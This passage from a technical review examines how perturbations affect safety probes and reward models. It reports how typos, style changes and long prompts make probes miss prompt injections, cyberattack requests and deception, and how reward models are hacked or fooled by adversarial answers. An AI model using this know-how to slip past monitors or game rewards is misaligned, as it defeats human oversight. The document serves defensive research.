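It cannot exceed ‖w‖ times the spectral norm of J_f, but it can be much smaller. Suppose there are two activations and two inputs, and the rows of J_f are (10, 0) and (0, 0.1). A probe with weights (1, 0) has a sensitivity of 10, and a probe with weights (0, 1) has a sensitivity of 0.1. Both weight vectors have length 1 and both probes use the same model, yet one is 100 times as sensitive as the other. (The margin divided by this slope is not a certificate, which needs a limit on the slope throughout a neighbourhood.)

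To make the score less sensitive, a developer can change

- the probe's weights, for instance through a penalty during training,
- the data used to fit the weights,
- the readout position or the layer, since each has its own f and J_f,
- the language model itself, as activation consistency training does.

The evidence below concerns robustness to noise. A probe that withstands noise may still fail on adversarial inputs, because the worst-case change in a linear score can be √d times the typical change.

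### Noise covariance and weight decay

Noise in the text reaches the probe as a change η in the activation vector a. Assume that η averages zero and has the covariance matrix Σ, whose entry Σᵢⱼ is the average of ηᵢηⱼ. If the target is t, the residual on the clean activations is r = w·a + b − t, and the squared error on the noisy ones is

(r + w·η)² = r² + 2r(w·η) + (w·η)².

The middle term averages to zero. The last one is a sum of products wᵢwⱼηᵢηⱼ, which average to wᵢwⱼΣᵢⱼ and add up to wᵀΣw. Hence

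average noisy loss = r² + wᵀΣw.

This holds for noise of any size because the score is linear in the activations. Weight decay is the correct penalty only if the noise is independent and equally strong in all directions, in which case Σ is σ² times the identity matrix and the penalty is σ²‖w‖².

*Physiological Noise Augmentation Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Speech* (2026) derives the general form of the penalty for networks that decode speech from brain recordings. A linear probe has no curvature, so the residual term in Bishop's expansion vanishes. Probes are usually trained with cross-entropy, and for small noise the penalty is then about ½y(1 − y)wᵀΣw, where y is the predicted probability.

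A small example shows how the noise covariance affects the probe. The activations are (1, 1) for one class and (−1, −1) for the other, with targets of 1 and −1. The noise has variance 1 in the first activation and 0.01 in the second. The table compares a probe trained with the correct penalty and one trained with weight decay of the same average strength.

| | Weight decay | Penalty wᵀΣw |
|---|---|---|
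| Weights | (0.40, 0.40) | (0.01, 0.98) |
| Score of a clean example | ±0.80 | ±0.99 |
| Standard deviation of the score under noise | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Errors under Gaussian noise | 2.3% | practically none |

Both activations are equally informative on clean data, so weight decay gives them equal weights. Changing its strength rescales both weights together and leaves the error rate at 2.3%. The covariance penalty moves nearly all the weight to the less noisy activation.

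Corrupting a prompt seems to shift a model's activations in a consistent direction, rather than adding noise equally in all directions. Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2026), in *Beyond the Bidirectional Promise*, altered prompts by swapping letters, deleting words or inserting look-alike characters. They trained linear probes to tell corrupted tokens from clean ones in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. At the best layer, accuracy was between 93.8% and 98.6%. If corruption merely added symmetric noise to clean activations, no linear classifier could exceed 75% on balanced data, since a threshold with every clean token on one side would have at least half of the corrupted tokens on that side too. Some of the accuracy may come from tokenisation, however, because a misspelt word often splits into unusual tokens, and the probes did not compare the same word with and without an error.

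A consistent shift also violates the assumption that η averages zero. If η averages μ instead, the loss gains a term 2r(w·μ), and Σ + μμᵀ replaces Σ in the penalty. A developer can avoid estimating μ or Σ by running clean and misspelt copies of the same messages through the model and penalising the average of (w·Δa)², where Δa is the difference between the two activation vectors.

### How far a typing error moves the activations

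David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, a workshop paper from the security company Zenity, measured how ordinary typing errors change a model's activations. They took 100 prompts of 100 to 300 words and replaced a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard. In Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 E4B, the activation vector at the altered token kept roughly the same length but rotated by 43° to 56° on average, depending on the model and layer.

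Rotating a vector of length R by an angle θ moves its tip by 2R sin(θ/2). This is 0.73R for 43° and 0.94R for 56°, so a single wrong letter moves the activation by roughly three quarters of its length or more. A Jacobian at the clean input describes infinitesimal changes and may be of very little use for predicting the effect of a change this large. The measurement also excludes errors that change the number of tokens in a word.

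The disturbance fades quickly in the tokens that follow. About ten tokens after the error, it is below 15% of its original size. A probe that reads only the last token of a message is therefore affected mainly by errors near the end, as measurements at layer 31 of the Llama model show:

| Change to the prompt | Tokens between change and readout | Rotation at the readout position | Movement relative to the vector's length |
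|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring key | 10 | 4.7° | 8% |
| Missing space | 10 | 3.4° | 6% |
| Question mark becomes a period | 1 | 7.9° | 14% |
| Question mark becomes a slash | 1 | 26.4° | 46% |
| Entirely different prompt | – | 34.6° | 59% |

In a short message, every error is near the end. For "What is the capital of Crance?", the rotation at the readout position was 44.2°, more than the average rotation between two unrelated prompts, although the model still answered Paris. The effects of errors also accumulate. When a second error came 15 or 25 tokens after the first, the disturbance was 1.8 to 2.0 times that of a single error.

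### What this does to detection

David and colleagues then trained probes on activations from layer 31 of Llama 3.1 8B to separate malicious messages from benign ones. The malicious messages included prompt injections, which are instructions meant to override the developer's, and requests for help with scams. The 168,440 messages came from 29 public datasets, and about a third were malicious.

The researchers trained the probes on clean messages, then added up to five errors to each test message, mostly near its end. They changed a final question mark to a period, mistyped a letter in the last word and another in an earlier word, capitalised a letter before a punctuation mark, and added or removed a final period. This altered an average of 3.3 characters per message. They present the combination as a stress test and do not claim it matches how people type.

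A linear probe on the last token detected 97.4% of clean malicious messages but only 85.4% of altered ones when its threshold was set to flag 1% of benign messages. Resetting the threshold for altered messages did not recover the loss. At a false-positive rate of 5%, detection fell only from 99.5% to 96.7%. The AUROC, which is the probability that a random malicious message scores higher than a random benign one, hardly changed (0.998 against 0.993). Because AUROC summarises performance over all thresholds, it can stay high even when detection falls sharply at the strict threshold a developer would use.

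The average change in score is just as misleading. The scores of malicious messages fell by a mean of 0.053, and the median change was close to zero, but the scores of one in 20 fell by at least 0.49.

The linear probe already had ordinary weight decay, which was evidently not enough at that strength. A more flexible classifier, a small neural network that read the same token, did not help either. It lost 12.5 percentage points, compared with 12.0 for the linear probe.

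### Retraining on altered messages

Training on misspelt messages penalises sensitivity to real errors without requiring a covariance estimate. David and colleagues retrained the linear probe on messages with random combinations of one to four errors and tested it on the fixed combination of five. Detection of altered messages rose from 85.4% to 93.8%, recovering about 70% of the accuracy lost to the alterations. Detection of clean messages stayed practically the same, at 97.5%.

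Some of the loss in detection remained even for errors that had occurred in training. When the researchers tested the errors one at a time, detection was lowest, at 93.8%, when a period was changed to a slash, and highest, at 98.0%, when a question mark was changed to a period. Perhaps no single weight vector at this position can both recognise malicious messages and ignore all of these errors.

### Reading after a fixed suffix

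The disturbance fades within about ten tokens, so the probe can read the activations at a later token. David and colleagues appended a neutral suffix of about 30 tokens to every message and retrained the linear probe to read the suffix's last token. The language model caches its intermediate results for earlier tokens, so it only has to process the suffix. After the probe has computed its score, the software restores the cache to its state at the end of the user's message, so the suffix does not affect the model's answer.

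| Linear probe | Clean messages detected | Altered messages detected |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the message | 97.4% | 85.4% |
| Same position, retrained on altered messages | 97.5% | 93.8% |
| End of the suffix | 99.3% | 98.7% |

The suffix worked best, although its probe had trained only on clean messages. The suffix also had a higher detection rate on clean messages, so it is not insensitive only because it carries less information about the message.

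Putting the suffix in a separate system block left about half as much rotation as putting the same text inside the user's message. The additional computation took less than 4 milliseconds for a single message and between 71 and 135 milliseconds for a batch of 32.

All these test messages came from the same datasets as the training messages. David and colleagues also left out one dataset at a time and tested the probe on it. In the seven datasets that contained both malicious and benign messages, the original probe detected on average only 38.9% of clean malicious messages at a false-positive rate of 1%. The suffix raised this to 47.2%, but it did not reduce the loss from typing errors, which was 4.5 percentage points with the suffix and 3.5 without. Testing on an unfamiliar dataset reduced detection far more than the typing errors did. The small losses from typing errors are not a sign of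 robustness, because a probe that detects few malicious messages has few detections to lose.

### Reading many tokens

A probe can also combine activations from many tokens. David and colleagues compared several such designs, following the classification in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). An attention probe takes a weighted average, with weights that depend on the activations. A MultiMax probe computes several scores for every token, takes the highest value of each score across tokens, and adds these values up.

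The researchers tested all the designs on two kinds of errors: the combination near the end of the message, and a mistyped letter in every second word. The table gives the change in detection, in percentage points, at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Probe | Errors near the end | Errors in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token | −12.0 | −6.9 |
| Linear, average of the last 16 tokens | −0.9 | −4.5 |
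| Small network, average of all tokens | −0.3 | −16.8 |
| Attention, all tokens | −0.5 | −3.8 |
| MultiMax, all tokens | −0.5 | −3.9 |

Averaging works well against a few errors, because a change in one token out of 16 has only a sixteenth of its usual effect. When errors occur throughout the message, they largely cancel if they are independent, but not if they all push the score the same way.

David and colleagues attribute the small network's large loss to its uniform average, which cannot give less weight to damaged tokens. This is plausible but not certain, because the network also differed from the linear probes in applying a non-linear function to every token. They did not test a linear probe that averaged the whole message, which would separate the two explanations. They tested the suffix only against errors near the end.

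Errors in every second word are a much harsher test than everyday typing. With these errors, another language model judged the answers to the clean and altered prompts equivalent in only 50% to 76% of cases, depending on the tested model and the type of prompt, compared with 82% to 96% for errors near the end. A changed score when every second word has an error may therefore partly reflect a real change in how the tested model handles the message.

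Activations moved similarly in all three models, but every detection result comes from one layer of one model. In the probe tests, the researchers also did not separate the effect of a misspelt token from that of splitting a word into different tokens.

#### Very long prompts

Kramár and colleagues studied another change that occurs in ordinary use, the length of the prompt. They used probes on activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts and conversations, then tested them on requests placed before, after or between large amounts of code. The benign long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, and the researchers built the malicious ones in a similar way.

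| Probe | Malicious long prompts missed | False alarms on benign long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention within rolling windows | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |

In a uniform average over a prompt of 900,000 tokens, a 90-token request gets 0.01% of the weight. Attention dilutes the request more slowly as the prompt grows. Suppose one informative token has an attention score of 8 and all others have a score of 0, giving unnormalised weights of e⁸ ≈ 2,981 and 1. The informative token gets 75% of the attention among 1,000 other tokens, but only 0.3% among 900,000.

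Taking a maximum avoids the dilution but causes more false alarms, because a longer text has more chances for a harmless token to score highly. As a compromise, the rolling-window probe computes an attention-weighted average within every stretch of ten tokens and keeps the highest, so a single odd token is less likely to decide the outcome. Training an attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but took 22 times the resources.

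Kramár and colleagues also passed uncertain cases to a slower classifier, a language model instructed to detect such requests. When they passed it the 8% of prompts on which the probe was least certain, the combination made fewer errors than either classifier alone, though the error bars were wide. Such a system might also catch many of the mistakes caused by typing errors, because a small change in score can flip a decision only if the score was already close to the decision threshold. It would miss some mistakes if some scores fall as far as they did in the Llama experiments, because a large drop can move a message's score past the uncertain range.

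### Changes of style

A model can express the same content in many styles, and a change of style alters far more of the text than a typing error does. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) tested whether probes for deception still work when the style changes. Four sizes of the Gemma 3 model answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once when told to be honest and once when told to give false answers. Kumar trained linear probes on the last token of each answer, then told the models to answer in one of eight styles, with 200 honest and 200 deceptive answers per style.

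| Model | AUROC, plain style | Average over eight styles | Worst style |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 1.000 | 0.652 | 0.499 (pirate) |
| 4B | 1.000 | 0.759 | 0.542 (robotic) |
| 12B | 1.000 | 0.609 | 0.566 (sarcastic) |
| 27B | 0.993 | 0.485 | 0.429 (robotic) |

With an AUROC of 0.5, the probe on the largest model had become no better than chance. Kumar suggests that larger models follow style instructions more closely, which overwrites the incidental features the probe had learned.

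In a second experiment, Kumar added answers in four of the styles to the training data and tested on the other four. The new probes had average AUROCs of 0.979 on the 4B model and 0.983 on the 27B model. Kumar concludes that narrow training data caused the collapse. But on the 27B model, the second experiment also used layer 34 instead of layer 27. A probe trained only on the plain style scored 0.485 on the same four test styles at layer 27 and 0.921 at layer 34, and the added training data raised the layer 34 score to 0.983. Most of the improvement on the 27B model thus seems to come from the change of layer, with a smaller but useful part from the varied data.

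These probes may also detect the instruction to deceive rather than a false answer. In 29% to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model may have answered correctly despite its instructions, yet the probes flagged these examples as reliably as the actual lies. The results may therefore not carry over to a model that deceives without being told to.

### Similar outputs and similar activations

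In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) show why a model's visible behaviour is an unreliable guide to a probe's exposure to noise. They altered 300 Wikipedia passages in six ways and ran them through four GPT-2 and two Qwen2.5 models, all small by current standards. They measured how much each model's continuations of the clean and altered passages differed, from 0 (identical) to 1. They also measured prediction loss, which rises when the text is less predictable to the model. The smallest GPT-2 model had a loss of 3.92 on clean passages.

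| Alteration | Difference in continuation, 5% altered | 30% altered | Prediction loss, 5% altered | 30% altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.54 | 0.88 | 6.10 | 7.21 |
| Keyboard errors | 0.51 | 0.80 | 5.91 | 7.19 |
| Random tokens | 0.18 | 0.58 | 4.81 | 8.57 |
| Random words | 0.21 | 0.57 | 4.67 | 7.38 |
| Synonyms | 0.13 | 0.42 | 4.21 | 5.43 |
| Shuffled tokens | 0.11 | 0.39 | 4.37 | 6.02 |

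The two measures rank the alterations differently. At 30%, random tokens raise the loss more than keyboard errors do but change the continuation less. The percentages are also not directly comparable, because some are of characters and others are of words. Altering 5% of characters affects about 23% of five-letter words.

In the smallest model, random characters and keyboard errors left the activations least similar to those for clean text, while shuffling left them comparatively similar. But a misspelt word often splits into more tokens, which shifts all later tokens. The comparison for spelling errors then matches activations from different words, so it overstates how much each word's representation has changed. David and colleagues avoided this problem in their rotation measurements by using only errors that preserved the number of tokens. Chan and colleagues did not test any monitoring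 probes, so their results do not show which alterations would change a probe's decisions.

### Concepts from sparse autoencoders

Researchers can train a sparse autoencoder on a language model's activations instead of training a probe for one property. The autoencoder represents each activation vector using a few active features from a large set, and people then try to match each feature to a concept. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) includes a test with harmless changes to the input. A language model produced 50 versions of an input, each with one word replaced by a synonym, and the researchers compared the most active features before and after the replacement.

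| Language model | Features in the autoencoder | Overlap of the most active features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 16,000 | 73.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 65,000 | 70.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16,000 | 71.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 131,000 | 68.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | 66.2% |

Swapping one word for a synonym replaced about 30% of the most active features. The inputs were short, typically 5 to 30 tokens, so a single word was a considerable part of the text. A synonym can also change the meaning slightly, so some of the turnover may be justified.

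A list of the most active features can change even if the activations hardly move. If the last feature on the list has a value of 0.51 and the first one left off has 0.50, a change of 0.02 is enough to swap them. This would barely affect the input to a monitor that uses the values, but it would change the input to one that checks only which features are on the list.

Li and colleagues also tested whether substituting a synonym could switch selected individual features on or off, and found that it never did. However, they chose the features with the highest or lowest values for each input, which have the largest margins. The result is reassuring for a monitor that relies on a strongly active feature but provides little evidence about features close to their threshold.

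### A Jacobian penalty for probes

None of the remedies in these experiments directly penalises the sensitivity ‖J_fᵀw‖. A limited search found no tests of such a penalty on monitoring probes. The closest match was a thesis, *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025), which introduces JACHESS, a method that regularises a language model's representations through their Jacobian and Hessian matrices.

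If the language model stays fixed, the Jacobian penalty, which is the average of ‖J_fᵀw‖² over the training messages, equals wᵀCw, where C is the average of J_fJ_fᵀ. Small Gaussian noise on the embeddings, with variance σ² in every coordinate, causes activation noise with a covariance of about σ²C. The Jacobian penalty is therefore a covariance penalty for this noise. Unlike weight decay, it accounts for the model amplifying some directions more than others.

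But C describes only small movements around the clean text, whereas typing errors also cause large jumps. Unless the small movements and the large jumps lie mainly in the same directions, a Jacobian penalty will probably protect a probe against typing errors less well than training on misspelt messages does. When the probe read the last token of the message, even training on misspelt messages recovered less of the loss than moving the readout position did.

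## Reward models and smooth scores

Developers use a reward model's scores as a training target, so any kind of answer it overrates becomes more common. Even just picking the highest-scoring answer from a sample has this effect. Suppose 1% of a language model's answers contain a formatting quirk that the reward model scores above everything else. A developer who samples 64 answers and keeps the top one will get the quirk with probability 1 − 0.99⁶⁴, or about 47%.

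Smooth scores might prevent some of these errors. Suppose true quality changes by at most 5 points per unit of distance between answers. Two answers at a distance of 0.1 then differ in quality by at most 0.5 points. If the reward model's scores for them differ by 2 points, at least 1.5 points of that difference must be an error. A smoother reward model has fewer peaks where the score rises faster than quality can, so training has fewer of these errors to find.

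### Which answers are close to each other?

The argument holds only if true quality changes gradually with the distance between answers. The number of changed characters doesn't meet this condition. Changing "x = 17" to "x = 11" in the last line of a proof alters one character, but it can turn a correct solution worth full marks into a wrong one worth none. A very large difference in score between two neighbouring answers may therefore be correct, and a penalty that forced the two scores together would make the reward model excessively invariant.

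In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) suggest a distance that reflects meaning, such as the distance between a language model's internal representations. They concede that even this may fail for reasoning tasks, where arguably only one answer in one format deserves a reward. Existing representations also reflect meaning imperfectly. David and colleagues found that one typing error in a short question rotated the activations more than switching to an unrelated prompt typically did. An ideal distance would have to separate good answers from bad ones, which is the reward model's task.

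The assumption is more plausible for open-ended answers, such as advice on a cover letter, because rewording one sentence rarely changes their quality much.

### Similar scores for paraphrases

A developer can avoid choosing a distance by collecting pairs of answers that deserve the same score. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) first measured how badly reward models fail on such pairs. They took RewardBench, a standard test in which a reward model should score the better of two answers higher, and altered its texts in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better. Some alterations imitate everyday noise, such as typing errors and paraphrases. Others are artificial, such as adding ten quotation marks on either side of the text, or apply only to code, mathematics or safety.

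Leading reward models of all sizes lost accuracy, some falling below the 50% expected from guessing. One cause appears in RewardBench's mathematics problems, where every correct solution puts the final answer in a box and every wrong one puts it under a heading. Swapping the two formats could lower accuracy from more than 95% to 73%, so the reward models had partly learned to recognise the box.

To make a reward model more robust, Wu and colleagues trained it with the loss

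(r(x, y) − s)² + α(r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²,

where r(x, y) is the model's score for answer y to prompt x, s is the score in the training data, and ỹ is a paraphrase of y written by another language model. The second term is a consistency penalty, with a weight α of 10.

They compared the consistency penalty with adding the paraphrases to the training data, which replaces the second term with (r(x, ỹ) − s)². Suppose the model scores the original answer correctly but its paraphrase 0.5 points too low. The second term is then 0.25 with added data and 2.5 with the consistency penalty. If the model overrates both versions equally, the consistency penalty is zero. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each reward model ranked correctly.

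| Category | Original: standard | Added data | Penalty | Altered: standard | Added data | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 93.0 | 90.5 | 78.3 | 80.8 | 82.6 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6 | 67.5 | 66.4 | 54.1 | 54.6 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 79.8 | 78.9 | 75.3 | 72.6 | 73.1 |
| Code and mathematics | 86.6 | 85.2 | 84.9 | 65.9 | 67.0 | 69.1 |

The penalty gave the best accuracy on altered comparisons in every category except safety, but it lowered accuracy on the original comparisons in all four. Wu and colleagues emphasise that it roughly halved the drop in accuracy caused by alterations in difficult chat, from 16.6 to 8.7 percentage points. Slightly more than half of this reduction comes from lower accuracy on the original comparisons rather than higher accuracy on the altered ones. In safety, the drop also shrank, although accuracy on the altered comparisons fell. Wu and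 colleagues consider the altered comparisons a better measure of quality because the original ones reward features such as the answer format.

The penalty sometimes helped least against paraphrases, even though they were the alteration used in training. In difficult chat, the loss from paraphrasing hardly changed (6.6 points before, 6.4 after), while the average loss from all other alterations fell from 17.1 to 8.9 points. The penalty may work mainly by making the model rely less on surface features in general.

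The penalty also improved a language model's answers. Wu and colleagues used each reward model to pick the best of 64 sampled answers, and in another experiment fine-tuned the language model on the answers picked. Answers obtained with the penalised reward model won up to 59% of comparisons against those obtained with the standard one. The language model that had written the paraphrases also judged these comparisons, and no people rated the answers. Other papers have since adopted the benchmark, including *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), which uses it to compare standard reward models with two methods for making them more robust.

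### Smooth scores from token to token

A reward model produces an output after every token of an answer, but standard training uses only the last one. The earlier outputs are mostly noise. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trains them as well by adding two penalties to the usual preference loss. If rₖ is the output after token k and r_K is the final score, the penalties are

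- Σₖ (rₖ − r_K)², which pulls every output towards the final score,
- Σₖ (rₖ − rₖ₊₁)², which pulls every output towards the next one.

For both penalties, training treats the second number as a fixed target, so the early outputs move towards the later ones. Nikulkov proves that when either penalty is minimised this way, the best output is the average final score given the text so far. If 60% of the continuations of a half-finished answer end with a score of 3 and 40% with a score of −2, the output at that point should be 1.

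This kind of smoothness still allows the score to jump when a token carries important information. In one example, an answer lists the first ten Fibonacci numbers but gives 10 instead of 8. The score drops sharply at the wrong number, then partly recovers as the later numbers are correct.

Nikulkov tested the method on seven models by comparing pairs of answers after only half of each answer. For the largest, Qwen3 32B, the share of correct rankings rose from 60.1% to 88.9%. Accuracy on complete answers stayed the same (93.5% before, 93.6% after). The smallest gain in halfway accuracy was from 52.3% to 57.6%, for Qwen3 1.7B. A separate experiment with Llama 3.1 8B used only the penalty on adjacent outputs and varied its weight:

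| Weight of the penalty | Accuracy on complete answers | Accuracy halfway | Average squared change per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.6% | 53.4% | 7.98 |
| 0.1 | 92.4% | 61.1% | 0.05 |
| 1 | 91.9% | 75.5% | 0.03 |
| 3 | 91.5% | 82.1% | 0.01 |
| 10 | 87.3% | 76.7% | 0.01 |

As the penalty weight increases to 3, halfway accuracy rises considerably, while accuracy on complete answers falls slightly. At a weight of 10, both fall, presumably because the penalty suppresses differences that matter.

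The better halfway scores did not lead to a better language model. Nikulkov used reinforcement learning to train one model with the smooth reward model and another with a standard one. A judge preferred the first in 33.7% of comparisons and the second in 34.3%, a difference well within chance. The smooth reward model did make training more efficient. This type of reinforcement learning normally needs an extra model to predict the final reward from a partial answer, and the smooth reward model can make that prediction itself. In the most efficient version, this reduced peak memory use by 27% and training time per step by 19%.

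The penalties compare successive stages of the same answer, so two nearly identical complete answers can still have very different final scores. This may explain the lack of improvement.

### Training on answers that fool the reward model

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, look for a reward model's errors instead of smoothing its scores. They train a language model, the attacker, to write answers that one reward model likes and another dislikes:

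1. For each prompt, set a threshold T equal to the average score R₁ that the target reward model gives to ordinary answers.
2. Use reinforcement learning to train the attacker. If R₁ is above T, its reward is R₁ − λR₂, where R₂ is the second reward model's score and λ is usually greater than 1. Otherwise its reward is lower.
3. Keep the answers on which the two reward models disagree much more than they do on ordinary answers.
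4. Pair each of these with an ordinary answer, label the ordinary one as better, and add about 1,000 such pairs to the training data.
5. Retrain the reward model from scratch and repeat the attack.

Bukharin and colleagues attacked three leading reward models and asked people to check the results. An attack succeeded if the reward model preferred the answer that people considered worse. For comparison, they also attacked the models by replacing words with synonyms.

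| Reward model | Success with synonyms | Success of the trained attacker | Example of an overrated answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 20% | 100% | Repeats the prompt |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 13% | 83% | Has gibberish in the middle of a long text |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 18% | 79% | Lacks punctuation |

The annotators checked only about 50 answers per method, and their verdicts sometimes differed from those of language models used as judges. For Llama-Nemotron, one of these models classified only 24% of the trained attacker's attempts as successes. The contrast with synonym swaps is still informative, because those are small changes that a smooth score should withstand. An answer that repeats the prompt is not a small variation on a good answer, so smoothness around good answers would not lower its score.

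Retraining hardly changed ordinary accuracy, which rose from 83.3% to 84.0% on RewardBench, but it had a clearer effect on the language model. In an experiment with 8-billion-parameter models, the language model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with a standard reward model. In a second experiment, which used another reward model's scores as the measure of true quality, the best result improved only slightly, and the main benefit was that quality declined less afterwards.

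After two rounds of retraining, the attacker no longer found successful answers. A different search might still find some, and this search misses any answer that both reward models overrate. The procedure takes about three times as much computation as ordinary training with a reward model. Adding many more than 1,000 adversarial pairs made the trained language model worse, possibly because the pairs are too similar.

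### Penalising the gradient of the reward

Penalties on the gradient of a learned reward predate today's language reward models. In adversarial imitation learning, a network D learns to distinguish an expert's actions from a learner's, and its output serves as the learner's reward. A common addition, borrowed from image generation, is the penalty λ(‖∇D‖ − 1)², with the gradient taken with respect to D's input. The target is 1 because the original method limits the Lipschitz constant of D to 1, and the best network within this limit has a gradient of norm 1 almost everywhere between the two kinds of examples. In imitation learning, the inputs are often positions and joint angles, for which a small change has a clear meaning.

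*RRPO* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) applies a related method to synthetic speech. It trains a speech generator to express emotions, using a reward model that recognises emotion in recordings. The generator follows the reward model's gradient directly, so any sharp peak in the score can misdirect training. With an ordinary reward model, the generator learned to produce mouth clicks and harsh consonants that raised the score but made the speech less natural.

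To make the reward model more robust, they perturb its internal embedding h in the direction that raises its loss fastest:

δ = ε × ∇L/‖∇L‖.

To first order, the loss at h + δ is L + ε‖∇L‖, so training on this loss penalises the size of the gradient. Wang and colleagues set ε to 0.5 and gave the perturbed loss a weight of 0.5, so the complete loss is approximately 1.5L + 0.25‖∇L‖. The perturbation does not pass through the layers below h, which process the sound itself.

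Twenty listeners rated the speech's naturalness 3.81 out of 5 with the robust reward model and 3.61 with the ordinary one. Emotional expression rose from 3.65 to 3.78, a difference that could be due to chance. The policy therefore improved, but the robust reward model was trained with softened labels and mixed recordings as well as perturbations, and the listeners did not rate the three changes separately. In a test of the reward model alone, adding the perturbations to the other two changes raised emotion-recognition accuracy from 52.7% to 54.8% on one dataset but lowered it slightly on two others.

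The same technique could work for text if the developer perturbs the token embeddings. An explicit penalty on the input Jacobian would also be easy to compute, because a reward model has a single output. The preference loss helps to fix the scale of the scores. If every score were halved, a gap of 3 between two responses would become 1.5, and the predicted probability that the higher-scoring one is preferred would fall from 95% to 82%.

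Such a penalty would act mainly on points between tokens, which no actual answer occupies. The experiments on paraphrases, adjacent tokens and adversarial answers did not test this penalty, so they can't show whether it would reduce reward hacking.

### Penalising the policy's gradient

Ackermann and colleagues leave the reward model unchanged and regularise the policy, which is the language model in training. Let V(φ) be the average score of the policy's answers when its weights are φ. Instead of maximising V(φ) alone, they maximise

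V(φ) − γ‖∇V(φ)‖²,

where the gradient is with respect to the weights φ.

This gradient measures how fast the average score changes with the policy's weights, whereas the reward model's input Jacobian measures how fast the score of one answer changes with that answer. The gradient can be small even if the input Jacobian is large, for instance if changing the weights hardly alters the answers, or if sharp rises and falls in the score average out over many answers. The study is therefore evidence about flatness in the policy's weights, not about a local-invariance penalty on the reward model.

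The penalty requires a second gradient at each training step. The program computes the gradient g of the loss −V, moves the weights by a small multiple ε of g, and computes the gradient g′ there, using the same answers. It then updates the original weights with

g + γ(g′ − g)/ε.

The fraction approximates half the derivative of ‖g‖², so the update lowers both the loss and the size of its gradient. In one mathematics experiment, the update took 150 milliseconds instead of 60, but generating the answers took 7.4 seconds, so the extra computation added little to the total time.

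The gradient is zero at the top of any smooth peak, however sharp, so the penalty acts on the surrounding slopes. If V falls by ½hx² at a distance x from the top, the squared gradient there is h²x². At x = 0.1, this is 0.01 for a broad peak with h = 1 and 100 for a sharp one with h = 100, so training tends to avoid the sharp peak.

#### From flat peaks to accurate scores

The theoretical argument connects flatness in the weights to flatness among answers, and then to the accuracy of the reward model on those answers. It treats each answer as a point in a continuous space and makes these assumptions:

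- The policy draws its answers from a Gaussian distribution with a fixed covariance, and suitable changes to the weights can shift its mean in any direction.
- The slope of the learned score changes by at most β per unit of distance.
- True quality has a finite Lipschitz constant L.

Suppose that shifting all answers by up to a distance D lowers the average score by at most a small amount m. Ackermann and colleagues show that the slope of the learned score at the policy's mean answer is then at most

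m/D + βD/2 + β × (average distance of an answer from the mean).

This bound limits how often two similar answers can have very different scores. Even if the peak is flat (m = 0), the last term remains. The result therefore depends heavily on the assumed limit β, which already rules out arbitrarily sharp corners in the score.

The last part of the argument concerns the preference loss. A pair of answers is sharp if the two are within a distance δ of each other but their scores differ by more than K. Their true quality differs by at most Lδ, which is assumed to be less than K. The true probability that an annotator prefers the higher-scoring answer is therefore at most σ(Lδ), where σ is the logistic function, while the reward model predicts at least σ(K). The two probabilities differ by at least σ(K) − σ(Lδ).

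The excess preference loss is the reward model's loss minus the loss of a perfect model. For a given pair, it is at least twice the squared difference between the predicted and the true probability. If a fraction P of the policy's pairs are sharp, averaging over all pairs gives

excess preference loss ≥ 2(σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² P.

For K = 2, Lδ = 0.5 and P = 0.1, the two probabilities are 0.881 and 0.622. Their difference is 0.258, and the bound is 2 × 0.258² × 0.1 ≈ 0.013. This is small compared with 0.693, the loss of a reward model that gives both answers in every pair the same score. Sharp pairs can raise the loss by more than 0.013, since the bound is only a minimum.

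The bound is a minimum, so it also doesn't show that a reward model without sharp pairs is accurate. When P = 0, it guarantees only that the excess loss is at least zero. Such a model can still have errors from other sources, which removing sharp pairs doesn't fix.

The assumptions are not literally true of language models, since text is discrete and a policy does not draw answers from a Gaussian. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on experiments to show that the method works for text.

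#### Experiments with a learned reward model

The usual defence against reward hacking is a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the starting model. Ackermann and colleagues first tested a variant called reference resets, which regularly replaces the starting model in the penalty with the current policy. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts and judged true quality with a separate reward model. Between resets, the policy's gradient shrank once the score stopped rising. At the same time, the peak became less sharp and the reward model's preference loss on the policy's answers fell.

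These quantities moved together, which fits the theory but does not prove that the smaller gradient caused the higher accuracy. For Pythia 1B, resets raised the share of summaries preferred to the reference summary from 62.2% to 78.1%. For Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the share was practically unchanged, at 82.0% with resets and 82.5% without.

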